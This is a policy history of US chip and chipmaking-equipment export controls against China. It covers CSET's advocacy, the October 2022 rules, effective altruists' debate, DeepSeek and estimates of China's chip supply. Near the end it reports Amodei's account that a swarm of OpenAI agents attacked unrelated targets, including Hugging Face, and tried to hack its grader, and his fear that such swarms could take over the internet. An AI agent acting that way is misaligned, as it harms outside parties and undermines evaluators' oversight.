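In their joint paper, Khan and Flynn argued that equipment makers would lose sales only temporarily. Controls would not reduce world demand for chips, so factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would expand to meet it and buy the machines that China could not. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said much the same after the Dutch government declined to renew a licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet scanner to China.

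The companies' exposure to China has since grown. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, China spent $38 billion with five American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers in 2024, which was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than it spent in 2022. A complete ban would therefore hurt them more in the short term than it would have in 2019. But the committee also found that some of these companies acknowledged they did not need the Chinese market for long-term growth, which supports Khan and Flynn.

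### Withholding machines while selling chips

Khan and Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to refuse to sell China chipmaking equipment but to keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial purposes. They opposed selling chips for use by the Chinese military or in state surveillance.

Flynn concluded that controls on AI chips would work only if strict controls on chipmaking equipment came first, because banning chip sales encourages import substitution. A Chinese electronics company that can buy good chips from Taiwan has little reason to buy worse ones from a subsidised factory at home. If a foreign government bans the sale, the company has to buy from the local factory, which gains income and experience and can improve its products. A ban on equipment instead limits what the local factory can make, while Chinese companies can still buy better chips abroad. They remain dependent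 on foreign suppliers, who can refuse particular customers or uses.

Flynn's example was the TaihuLight supercomputer. American export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the machine, so China used processors of its own design. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Flynn wrote that the episode gave the Chinese processor industry experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned. He added that the Chinese processors may have come from a factory with imported American equipment, though nobody had established who made them.

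The case shows that China could replace a chip it could no longer buy. It is a poor guide to what ordinary companies would do, because a government building a national showpiece will accept costs that a business competing on price cannot.

Flynn's argument could also count against equipment controls. If a ban on chips leads China to make chips, a ban on machines should lead it to make machines. He answered that the machines are much harder to make, and that existing equipment controls had not prompted much import substitution. But those controls were weak. Khan found in his CSET survey of the rules that officials had mostly approved export licences for chip technology, and that American sales of chipmaking equipment to China had more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. Chinese factories that could still buy foreign machines had no pressing need for local ones, so their behaviour was weak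 evidence of how they would respond to a real ban.

The survey also shows that the rules covered some lithography and deposition machines but no etching tools, process control tools or graphics processors. Washington would have needed a new rule to add etching tools. Advanced lithography machines were already on the control lists, so governments only had to start refusing licences. The Dutch had begun to do this before Khan and Flynn's joint paper appeared in April 2020, so the paper cannot have caused the decision, which the two researchers praised as a start.

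### How severe the proposal was

The plan allowed chip sales but would have been very hard on Chinese factories. The 45 nm generation reached mass production in 2007, so the proposed limit covered technology that was already 13 years old. Of the 26 chipmakers that had or planned factories at that level or better in 2019, eight were Chinese. Khan and Flynn expected that China's factories in this range might have to close as their imported machines wore out.

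They estimated the effect of equipment controls on China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity. Chinese companies had 15.2% of the total in 2020, but only 3% after an adjustment that gave more weight to advanced chips. If the controls caused China to lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below, these shares would fall to 10.6% and 0.2%. These lower figures show the effect of complete success but do not measure its likelihood.

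The plan was looser than a chip ban in one respect, because it would have let a Chinese technology company with no military or surveillance business keep buying the best AI chips available and using them to train advanced systems. That is a serious gap for someone who fears that any developer could lose control of such a system. Khan and Flynn were mainly concerned with weapons, surveillance and human rights, and did not discuss losing control of AI in their paper.

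The plan could still help safety researchers later. If a handful of allied countries remained the only source of advanced chips, their governments could decide who received enough computing power to build a dangerous system. They could also sell chips only to buyers who followed safety rules, which might have helped to enforce an agreement with China, though none of the three papers proposed this.

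This kind of leverage is also hard to use. A supplier may not know who ends up with a chip after resale, and once a government has cut off one buyer, others will start looking for alternatives. According to Khan and Flynn, China already wanted independence in chips by 2030, so it already knew that dependence was risky. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, later took up the idea of restricting tools and components but not the final product. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he called this a "jet-engine strategy" and acknowledged that it could be costly.

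### Taking the argument to Congress

On 10 September 2020, Matheny testified before the House Budget Committee. In his written testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny, 2020), he asked Congress to support chip factories at home and to work with allies on "multilateral export controls" on the equipment needed for advanced chips, but he did not call for a ban on chip sales. He wrote that the United States and its allies made more than 90% of that equipment, and cited Khan and Flynn's paper.

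Matheny also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and Robert Work was its vice-chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, particularly extreme ultraviolet and immersion scanners, the two types Khan had identified in 2019.

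CSET says that the commission cited its research, and CSET's founding director helped to write the commission's recommendations. The centre's argument clearly reached the commission, but it is harder to say whether the commissioners would have recommended something else without it, because Schmidt and Work had been urging a stronger response to China since before CSET existed.

Later that month, Khan testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, Khan (2021) asked for tighter equipment controls, coordinated with allies, and for money to build American factories. He also warned that AI systems were "fragile and error-prone" and called for joint safety research with allies. He said the United States should look for ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

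This was close to the concern that had led Open Philanthropy to fund the centre, but Khan gave cooperation with China a single sentence and spent most of his testimony on how the United States could stay ahead. That advice is in tension with a grant meant to correct an excessive interest in superiority. One can reconcile the two by arguing that a secure lead reduces the pressure to hurry, or that allied control over chips is useful whatever the allies later decide to do with it. Khan and Matheny made neither argument to Congress.

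CSET describes itself as nonpartisan and says it does not advocate policies, though its publications may include researchers' views on what would improve security. In practice, this allowed a good deal of advice. Flynn's paper had "recommendations" in its title, and both witnesses told Congress what it should do.

### China's AI and America's immigrants

Matheny told the House committee that the United States led the world in AI "by most measures", and cited Ding's 2018 index among several others. He warned against underestimating China, but said imitating it was not a winning strategy. He argued that America's advantages were an open society, competitive companies and strong alliances. The United States paid for only 28% of the world's research and development, but together with its allies it paid for more than half.

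Khan and Flynn made a similar correction for chips. Counting all Chinese chip factories made China look like a major power in the industry, but the 3% figure showed how few of them made advanced chips. For chips near the leading edge (16 nm or below), the adjusted Chinese share was 1.1%, and even that included factories that existed largely on paper.

By March 2021 Khan sounded more worried. He told the Senate that China's research spending had caught up with America's, that it produced more than twice as many science and technology graduates each year, and that on current trends it would become the world's largest chipmaker. This is compatible with Matheny's account, since a country can be behind and catching up. But an official who hears that America's lead may not last has more reason to rush than one who hears that it is comfortably ahead.

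Both men also wanted easier immigration for scientists and engineers. Matheny reported that more than half of the computer scientists with master's degrees or doctorates working in the United States were born abroad, and he recommended broader and faster routes to permanent residency. In his spoken remarks, according to VentureBeat's *Congress probes how AI will impact U.S. economic recovery*, he said skilled immigration had been key to winning the Second World War and the Cold War. Khan added that most foreigners who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there.

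Immigration mattered for chips as well as AI. Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt of CSET argued that American chip companies depended on foreign graduates, so large new immigration restrictions would undermine the effort to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. Attracting Chinese talent could also help preserve an American lead without a new embargo. This was a less hostile way to compete, though Beijing was unlikely to welcome losing its best engineers.

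The advice to control exports had better political prospects than the advice to admit more skilled foreigners. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a study from Dafoe's centre at Oxford that Khan co-wrote, assessed how likely the US government was to use each of ten tools for national security purposes, but made no recommendations. It listed export controls as already in use and likely to be used further, and gave weakening a rival's AI and chip industries as one possible motive. It judged major reforms to admit more skilled foreigners unlikely, and noted that they could make it easier for technology to leak abroad. Closer screening of foreign students and workers, which CSET's researchers feared would drive talent away, had already begun.

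## October 2022: the chip controls, and how far safety researchers caused them

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Khan and Flynn had proposed the equipment controls two and a half years earlier, but they wanted American companies to keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. By the time the rules came out, Khan worked for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Some critics concluded that people who feared an AI catastrophe, funded by effective altruists, had caused a major change in American policy towards China.

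### What the rules restricted

Part of the plan was already public. At the end of August, officials had told the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD that the government was restricting sales of their high-end graphics processors to China. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, this partial disclosure caused confusion and weeks of criticism before the October rules set out the full plan.

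The rules covered advanced chips, the software for designing them, the machines for manufacturing them, and components for those machines. Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* how Gregory Allen of CSIS thought these controls fitted together. A Chinese company that can no longer buy Nvidia's best processors may try to design its own, which is harder without American software. If it manages with older software, it still needs a factory, and the factory can no longer buy the most advanced American machines. A Chinese toolmaker that wants to supply the factory will struggle to get components. Allen thought such toolmakers would be "starting from scratch" in an industry with seven decades of experience.

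BIS used most of its legal tools at once. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, lists them. BIS added high-end chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers to its control list. It required a licence for controlled chips and related technology if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer or a chip factory in China. New foreign direct product rules extended the controls to many goods made abroad with American technology. Americans also needed a licence to help China develop or produce certain chips, even just to service machines already there. Many American executives and engineers in the Chinese chip industry soon resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

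Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40% in November. TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which all had operations in China, received one-year licences. The United States had acted before the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join, but in December both reportedly agreed to adopt their own controls. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization the same month.

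### The reasons the government gave

In its official justification for the rule, BIS warned that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and track its own citizens. CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) argued that national security had prompted the rule but that human rights were "not an afterthought".

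Officials also described a more general aim. In a speech on 16 September, Jake Sullivan, the National Security Adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

Two weeks later, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, explained how officials chose what to restrict. They looked for technologies that take a long time to copy, and they wanted allies to take part so that foreign companies would not take over the sales. He said there was "pretty broad consensus" on the central role of chipmaking equipment. This reasoning is close to the chokepoint argument in CSET's papers, although any experienced export control official might have reached it without them.

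Chhabra said that America had to lead in three families of technology: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He said that computing included AI applications "to some degree", but he did not present the strategy as mainly about AI.

The official case for the rules did not mention the danger that an AI system might escape human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former administration officials for a study of Biden's China policy, and reports that AI safety became part of the administration's efforts to agree on safeguards with Beijing only late in his term. Some officials may have privately worried about this danger in 2022, but they could justify the rules without it.

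### How effective altruists reacted

Clare published his post a week after the rules came out. Their strength surprised him, and so did the lack of discussion about how they might affect other dangers.

He first asked how much the rules would slow Chinese AI, and whether the delay would last years or decades. The answer depended on whether allies joined in and how well China responded. He thought the controls might eventually spur China to build a powerful AI industry that did not depend on the United States.

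His second question was how the controls would affect the risk of war. Countries that depend on each other's trade have more to lose by fighting, so cutting those ties could make conflict more likely, though Clare found the evidence surprisingly mixed. The controls could also reduce the risk by delaying the moment when a rising country overtakes the leading one, if that is the most dangerous time.

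He also asked whether the hostility would make it harder to cooperate on climate change, pandemics and the use of space. Clare did not think cooperation would solve every problem, and thought competition between countries sometimes makes the world more resilient.

The replies were divided. Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI risk, was impressed that somebody in the government had worked out how to hit China's chip and AI industries hard while limiting the damage elsewhere. A commenter called aogara expected the rules to delay Chinese AI by a few years, but also expected America to lose its influence. If China stopped relying on American chips, Washington could no longer threaten to withhold them to make Chinese developers follow safety standards. On this view, a delay of a few years matters a great deal if dangerous AI is close, but people who expect it later should care more about keeping influence.

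To show that China was already developing alternatives, aogara mentioned CodeGeeX, a Chinese language model trained on Huawei processors. Wei Dai pointed out that TSMC had manufactured those processors in Taiwan and would no longer be allowed to make them for China.

Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes for a Chinese university, thought Beijing would conclude from the rules that it was in an arms race, which would encourage it to spend more on AI. Thomas Kwa replied to another sceptic that the rules could also reduce the number of competitors and make it more likely that an American company would build advanced AI first. He did not say whether these effects outweighed the increased risk of conflict.

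Another commenter, ofer, challenged the assumption that the Chinese government cared less about AI catastrophe than the American government did. In reply, aogara, who knew of no major Chinese group that shared the concern, said that OpenAI and DeepMind took the danger seriously and that American officials would be easier to persuade. But ofer cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for research into the risks of superintelligence.

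In the thread, Charles He thought it very unlikely that fear of transformative AI, as Holden Karnofsky and other effective altruists used the term, had even partly motivated the rules. He assumed officials thought AI was important in the way most large companies did. Nobody in the thread claimed credit for the policy, and Clare relied on press reports and think-tank analysis to explain it. Ordinary members of the movement evidently had not organised a campaign for the rules, but a few well-placed officials could have influenced the rules without saying so on a public forum.

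### Jacobin's case

Jacob Davis made the accusation directly in *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an opinion piece in the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He wrote that public documents showed longtermists had been "key players" in President Biden's decision. A year later, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, he went further, claiming that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

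Davis was right about the two most important careers. Khan and Matheny had both asked Congress for equipment controls. Khan joined the National Security Council staff as a director for technology and national security in April 2021, a month after his Senate testimony. Matheny held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, including head of the national security division in the science and technology office. Advising on export controls would have been normal for either of them.

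Davis did not show what they advised once they were in government. He inferred their influence from their published views and their jobs. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, since people usually bring their opinions to work, and a president's staff may hire them for those opinions. But an official can also lose an argument, or just work out the details of a decision his superiors have already made.

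Davis's other examples were weaker. Kevin Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and joined CSET only in February 2022, eight months before the rules. Davis took Wolf's praise of the controls before Congress in 2023 as evidence that Wolf knew the motives of the people who wrote them. But in the passage Davis quoted, Wolf was explaining that BIS had chosen a legal route that did not require it to seek public comments first.

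Davis also treated Eric Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission, as part of the same movement, citing ties between Schmidt's philanthropy and longtermists. But Schmidt had wanted a stronger response to China before CSET existed, and those ties do not show that he shared longtermists' reasons for wanting one.

Davis also misdated the commission's advice to stay two generations ahead of China, attributing it to a 2019 report, three years before the rules. The advice comes from the final report of March 2021, after the Trump administration had already restricted several Chinese technology companies. The earlier date makes the commission look more like the origin of the policy than it was.

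Davis's first article ended with a much more cautious claim than it began with. He wrote that if longtermists had not directly produced the policy, it at least had their "enthusiastic approval and close monitoring", but people often approve of policies they had no part in making.

### How closely the rules followed CSET's advice

The rules only partly matched the advice. Both treated chipmaking equipment as a chokepoint, and both were based on the assumption that China could not soon replace it. But the rules restricted chip sales to civilian companies as well as to the military, which Khan and Flynn had argued against. The equipment rules were in one respect milder than the advice, since Khan had wanted to withhold the machines for making chips at 45 nm and below, while BIS aimed at the most advanced chips.

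Allen's analysis, as Clare reports it, suggests why officials rejected the advice on chips. The United States had already banned sales of the best chips to China's military, but the Chinese government deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations. Since officials could not tell which buyers were safe, they stopped sales to all of them. This was a practical problem with Khan and Flynn's plan, which depended on telling military and civilian buyers apart.

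Sullivan's new aim was also more ambitious than the commission's minimum lead of two generations. Safety researchers may have helped build the case for a lead, but the administration then sought a larger one.

### Earlier restrictions and other advocates

The first Trump administration had already tried most of the methods that BIS combined in 2022. The defence act for fiscal 2019 barred US agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, and the communications regulator later designated both as threats to national security (Phenomenal World, 2025). BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, citing the company's evasion of sanctions on Iran, and added a foreign direct product rule for it in 2020. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet scanner to China. In December 2020, BIS listed the foundry SMIC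 for supporting the Chinese military.

Huawei's listing came before Khan's first paper on equipment, so the government did not need CSET to tell it that chips could be used against a Chinese company. Concern about supercomputers is older still. *The United States Announces Export Controls* notes that in 2016, more than two years before CSET opened, a report from the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy warned that losing American leadership in semiconductors would severely damage national security. Davis thought the rule's warning about supercomputers and nuclear weapons sounded like a CSET paper, but government agencies had their own reasons to write it.

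The 2022 controls covered a whole country and several stages of production, whereas earlier measures had singled out particular companies. In *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, Ana Swanson (2022) of the New York Times contrasted the "scattershot" Trump measures with a more comprehensive policy, which experts thought was the broadest set of export controls in a decade. CSET had more to offer on these broader controls, because its researchers had mapped the supply chain step by step and estimated which machines China could not replace.

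Schmidt's network also had direct access to the administration. Sullivan gave his September speech at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt led and which continued the commission's work. The project had cited Karnofsky's writing on transformative AI, according to aogara, so its ideas overlapped with those of safety researchers. But it focused mainly on national competitiveness, which was reason enough to favour the controls.

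The best evidence that CSET's research itself mattered comes from the Carnegie Endowment's study. The Treasury Department believed that China would simply adapt to a ban by making its own chips. Carnegie's researchers contrasted this view with work by CSET and the AI commission on how hard that would be. The dispute mattered because controls that China could quickly get around would have cost American companies sales for little benefit.

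Carnegie does not report that anyone used CSET's papers to win the argument in a meeting. Its main sources, former officials, may also remember their decisions as better reasoned than they were, a risk Carnegie acknowledges. Still, the account supports the moderate claim that CSET probably gave supporters of the controls better arguments and a clearer idea of what to restrict. CSET is less likely to have determined whether the administration restricted China's access to chips at all, given what the previous administration had done and how many others wanted action.

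None of this shows that fear of an AI catastrophe motivated the policy. Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because of that fear, but the officials who found CSET's research useful did not have to share the fear. An official who cared only about missiles could have read Khan's papers and reached the same conclusion.

### Toner's account: machines before chips

In a 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Helen Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, how she felt about the centre's influence on the controls. She did not deny that it had some, but said its research had focused on chipmaking equipment and that the case for restricting chips was more complicated.

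Toner judged export controls by what the buyer would do instead. A ban on selling a country light bulbs would fail, because it could buy them anywhere. Extreme ultraviolet scanners have no alternative source, so withholding them could seriously slow China's efforts to build its own supply chain, and China would continue to depend on American chips. She thought this gave the United States and its allies a considerable advantage without antagonising China very much.

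Wiblin was surprised by the last point, since denying a country such machines looks hostile. Toner answered that by 2015 China already assumed the United States would do something like this, and that the measures against ZTE and Huawei confirmed its suspicions. She concluded that the equipment controls probably made little difference to Chinese attitudes, but that the effect of the chip controls was more debatable. She also noted that China did not retaliate much at first in 2022.

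As late as 2017 China had spent little on developing its own equipment, which gives some reason to doubt this. A government that fully expected to lose access to foreign machines would probably have spent more on replacing them. The pressure on ZTE and Huawei came later and may have changed the government's expectations, but in that case American actions did affect China's behaviour.

Toner has an interest in separating CSET's original idea from the later policy's problems, but the papers from 2019 and 2020 support her account. However, a later CSET report found that China's military relied on American technology, and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, for its AI chips. A reader could easily take that as an argument for stopping chip sales to China.

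### A policy without an agreed aim

Toner's larger criticism was that supporters of the controls never agreed on what the controls were for. She said "China bad" was one of the few things Washington could agree on, so a measure that would hurt China could win support without a common goal or any way of telling whether it was working.

She thought the original reasons did not fit the policy well. A drone carries a small chip, not a data-centre chip, and the face or speech recognition used in surveillance does not need huge clusters either. Restricting the best data-centre chips makes more sense as a way to stop China from building very advanced AI, which is how supporters later justified it. Her objection does not apply to the whole rule, since designing nuclear weapons does require supercomputers. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was defining victory as a larger share of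 the chip market, which would make selling chips to China a success.

Former officials gave the Carnegie Endowment a similar account. The administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a small number of technologies. One former senior official said the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". This makes it harder to tell who caused the policy. People worried about nuclear weapons, surveillance, economic competition or uncontrollable AI could all support the same rule, and nobody can tell from its text which of them made the difference.

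It also meant that safety researchers could not count on officials to carry out the part of the policy the researchers had argued for. Toner said that the equipment controls received too little attention as the debate moved to chips, and that the government did not implement them particularly well or rigorously. She had not checked the details herself, but colleagues who followed the subject closely were asking why officials had granted so many licences.

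If she is right, the United States came close to what Flynn had warned against in 2020, a ban on chips without strict equipment controls. The chip controls have sent customers to Chinese factories, and every licence that lets one of those factories buy better machines makes it easier for the factory to serve them.

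## Does denying China chips make AI safer? The argument since 2022

Officials could defend the October 2022 rules without any theory of AI safety, but safety researchers who support the controls need one. Their case comes down to five claims:

1. Building the most capable AI takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Under the controls, China can neither make nor obtain enough of them.
3. The American lead in AI therefore grows.
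4. The leader uses the extra time to make AI safer.
5. This gain outweighs the costs, which include lost influence over China, more hostility and a higher risk of war.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. When Dario Amodei defended the controls in January 2025, he argued only for the first three.

Evidence can largely settle the claims about how many chips AI needs and how many China has, although the figures are estimates. Researchers can also measure the American lead, but not how large it would have been without the controls. Whether a leader uses its extra time for safety depends on companies and governments, and 2026 is the first year with much evidence of how they behave. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the last claim, because judging it means weighing a gain against several harms that have no common unit, the worst of which is a war that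 may never happen.

### DeepSeek and the cost of a good model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and charged very little for it. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. If good models were this cheap, withholding chips seemed to achieve little. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding China up, because engineers short of chips were learning to do more with each one.

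Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He began with scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But a developer with $10 million will still spend it all to reach about 46%, because a better model is worth so much more. Efficiency gains therefore don't reduce the demand for chips.

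He also denied that DeepSeek's figure was surprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek was competing with American models from up to a year earlier, and he thought its V3 model was about as good as those models would have been on half the budget. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as they did without departing from the trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

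The $5.6 million covered only training one model. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed the main American companies had only two or three times as many. If those numbers were right, DeepSeek was a well-equipped company with very good engineers, and he doubted a shortage of chips had been the main reason for its inventiveness. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that people had linked the low price to a stereotype about cheap Chinese goods.

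Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek, gave only a rough figure for his own model's cost, so outsiders could not check his calculation. He also left out R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that learned to reason by trial and error. A commenter asked why in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The team behind a well-known AI benchmark thought R1-Zero mattered more than R1.

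Later events mostly support him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Anthropic has kept the same position. Tarun Chhabra, who had explained the Biden administration's technology strategy in 2022, testified to the Senate for Anthropic in 2025. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

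Amodei's figures also imply a serious limit on how much chip controls can improve safety. If the cost of a given model falls fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power can build the same model about two years later, or sooner if its own supply grows. Controls can keep China away from the newest systems for a while, but if a particular level of capability is dangerous in careless hands, someone with few chips will eventually be able to reach it.

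### How many chips China can get

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

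The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's production shows how much depends on that stock and on substitutes:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Memory they use |
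|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in volume |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By then memory should be easier to get, and the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more, because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography machines. Even on an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

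The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar answer using assumptions that deliberately favoured Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Those chips would still provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and, because Nvidia is growing faster, 2% in 2027.

Both estimates measure theoretical processing speed. Epoch finds a smaller gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of work, and considers Huawei strongest at linking many weak chips into one system. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, which probably widens the real gap. The comparison also covers only Huawei and Nvidia. China has other chip designers, and Nvidia sells worldwide, so neither total measures the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

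China got some of its AI chips from abroad despite the controls. Amodei argued in 2025 that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million might be physically hard to smuggle. But The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used two, so this was enough for more than 1.4 million chips. Amodei may well be right about smuggling finished chips, but more got past the controls as dies, at an earlier stage of production.

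Estimates of smuggling are the least reliable numbers in this debate, because the people who know the true figures have reason to hide them. Epoch instead estimated how much smuggling could matter at most. It supposed that in 2028 Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, which would cost over $40 billion. Even then, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers can also rent computing power in other countries, which the BIS rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that leading American developers had about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, including rented computing, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Despite this gap, Chinese companies have built models not far behind the American ones, so it is not obvious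 that they lack "enough" computing power.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The estimates below measure different things:

| Estimate | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | 7–10 months | DeepSeek-V3 against older American models of similar quality |
| Epoch, cited by ChinaTalk | About 7 months | Average delay between American and Chinese models, by date of public release |
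| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | The same, plus two months for American models still in private use |
| Amodei, November 2026 | 6–12 months | His general estimate for American and Chinese models |
| IFP, cited by ChinaTalk | About 13 months | The lead that American computing power alone should produce |

ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's personal estimate.

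None of this yet shows the widening lead that some supporters of the controls promised. Amodei made his two estimates almost two years apart, and they largely overlap, although the earlier one concerned a single model. The controls may still have had an effect, since China might have caught up without them.

IFP's explanation is that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of the expected 13 months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A developer can collect these answers by sending millions of questions to an American system. IFP had little evidence for its estimate. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a company that is a few months behind can also buy training data that has since become cheap and copy methods that others have shown to work. Helen Toner made a similar point in 2025 when she called DeepSeek a "fast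 follower", according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts China holding competitive advantage over the US*.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. ChinaTalk's summary of its disclosures includes about 13 million exchanges by MiniMax and 151 million by Alibaba. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning, and says early evidence suggests this and other defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%. It expects distillers to find ways around the defences. These are a company's claims about its competitors, so they deserve some caution. Still, if the defences hold and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If the gap stays at seven months, either the defences are failing or chips matter less than IFP thinks.

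A country could also steal a finished model. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected to Amodei's picture of a world in which only America and its allies had AI smarter than almost all humans. The reader argued that China and several other countries would by default steal the first such models almost immediately, but conceded that China might not have enough chips to run them at a competitive scale. Chip controls would then limit how much China could use a stolen model, but would not stop it from obtaining a dangerous one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation for how close Chinese developers remain. All three are ways around a lead in chipmaking, and tighter rules on chip sales would address only some of them.

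### Whether the leader spends its lead on safety

A long lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it for that purpose. In 2025 Amodei described other uses for it. He contrasted a "bipolar" world, in which both the United States and China have millions of chips and very powerful AI, with a "unipolar" one, in which only the United States and its allies do. He preferred the unipolar world because it would keep China from military dominance. He thought America might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems.

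By September 2026 that same process worried him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

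Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers. He believed there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of development, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

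The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei ruled out a slowdown that let China overtake the United States, and still backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". By then, he believed the controls made it possible to slow down without losing the US lead.

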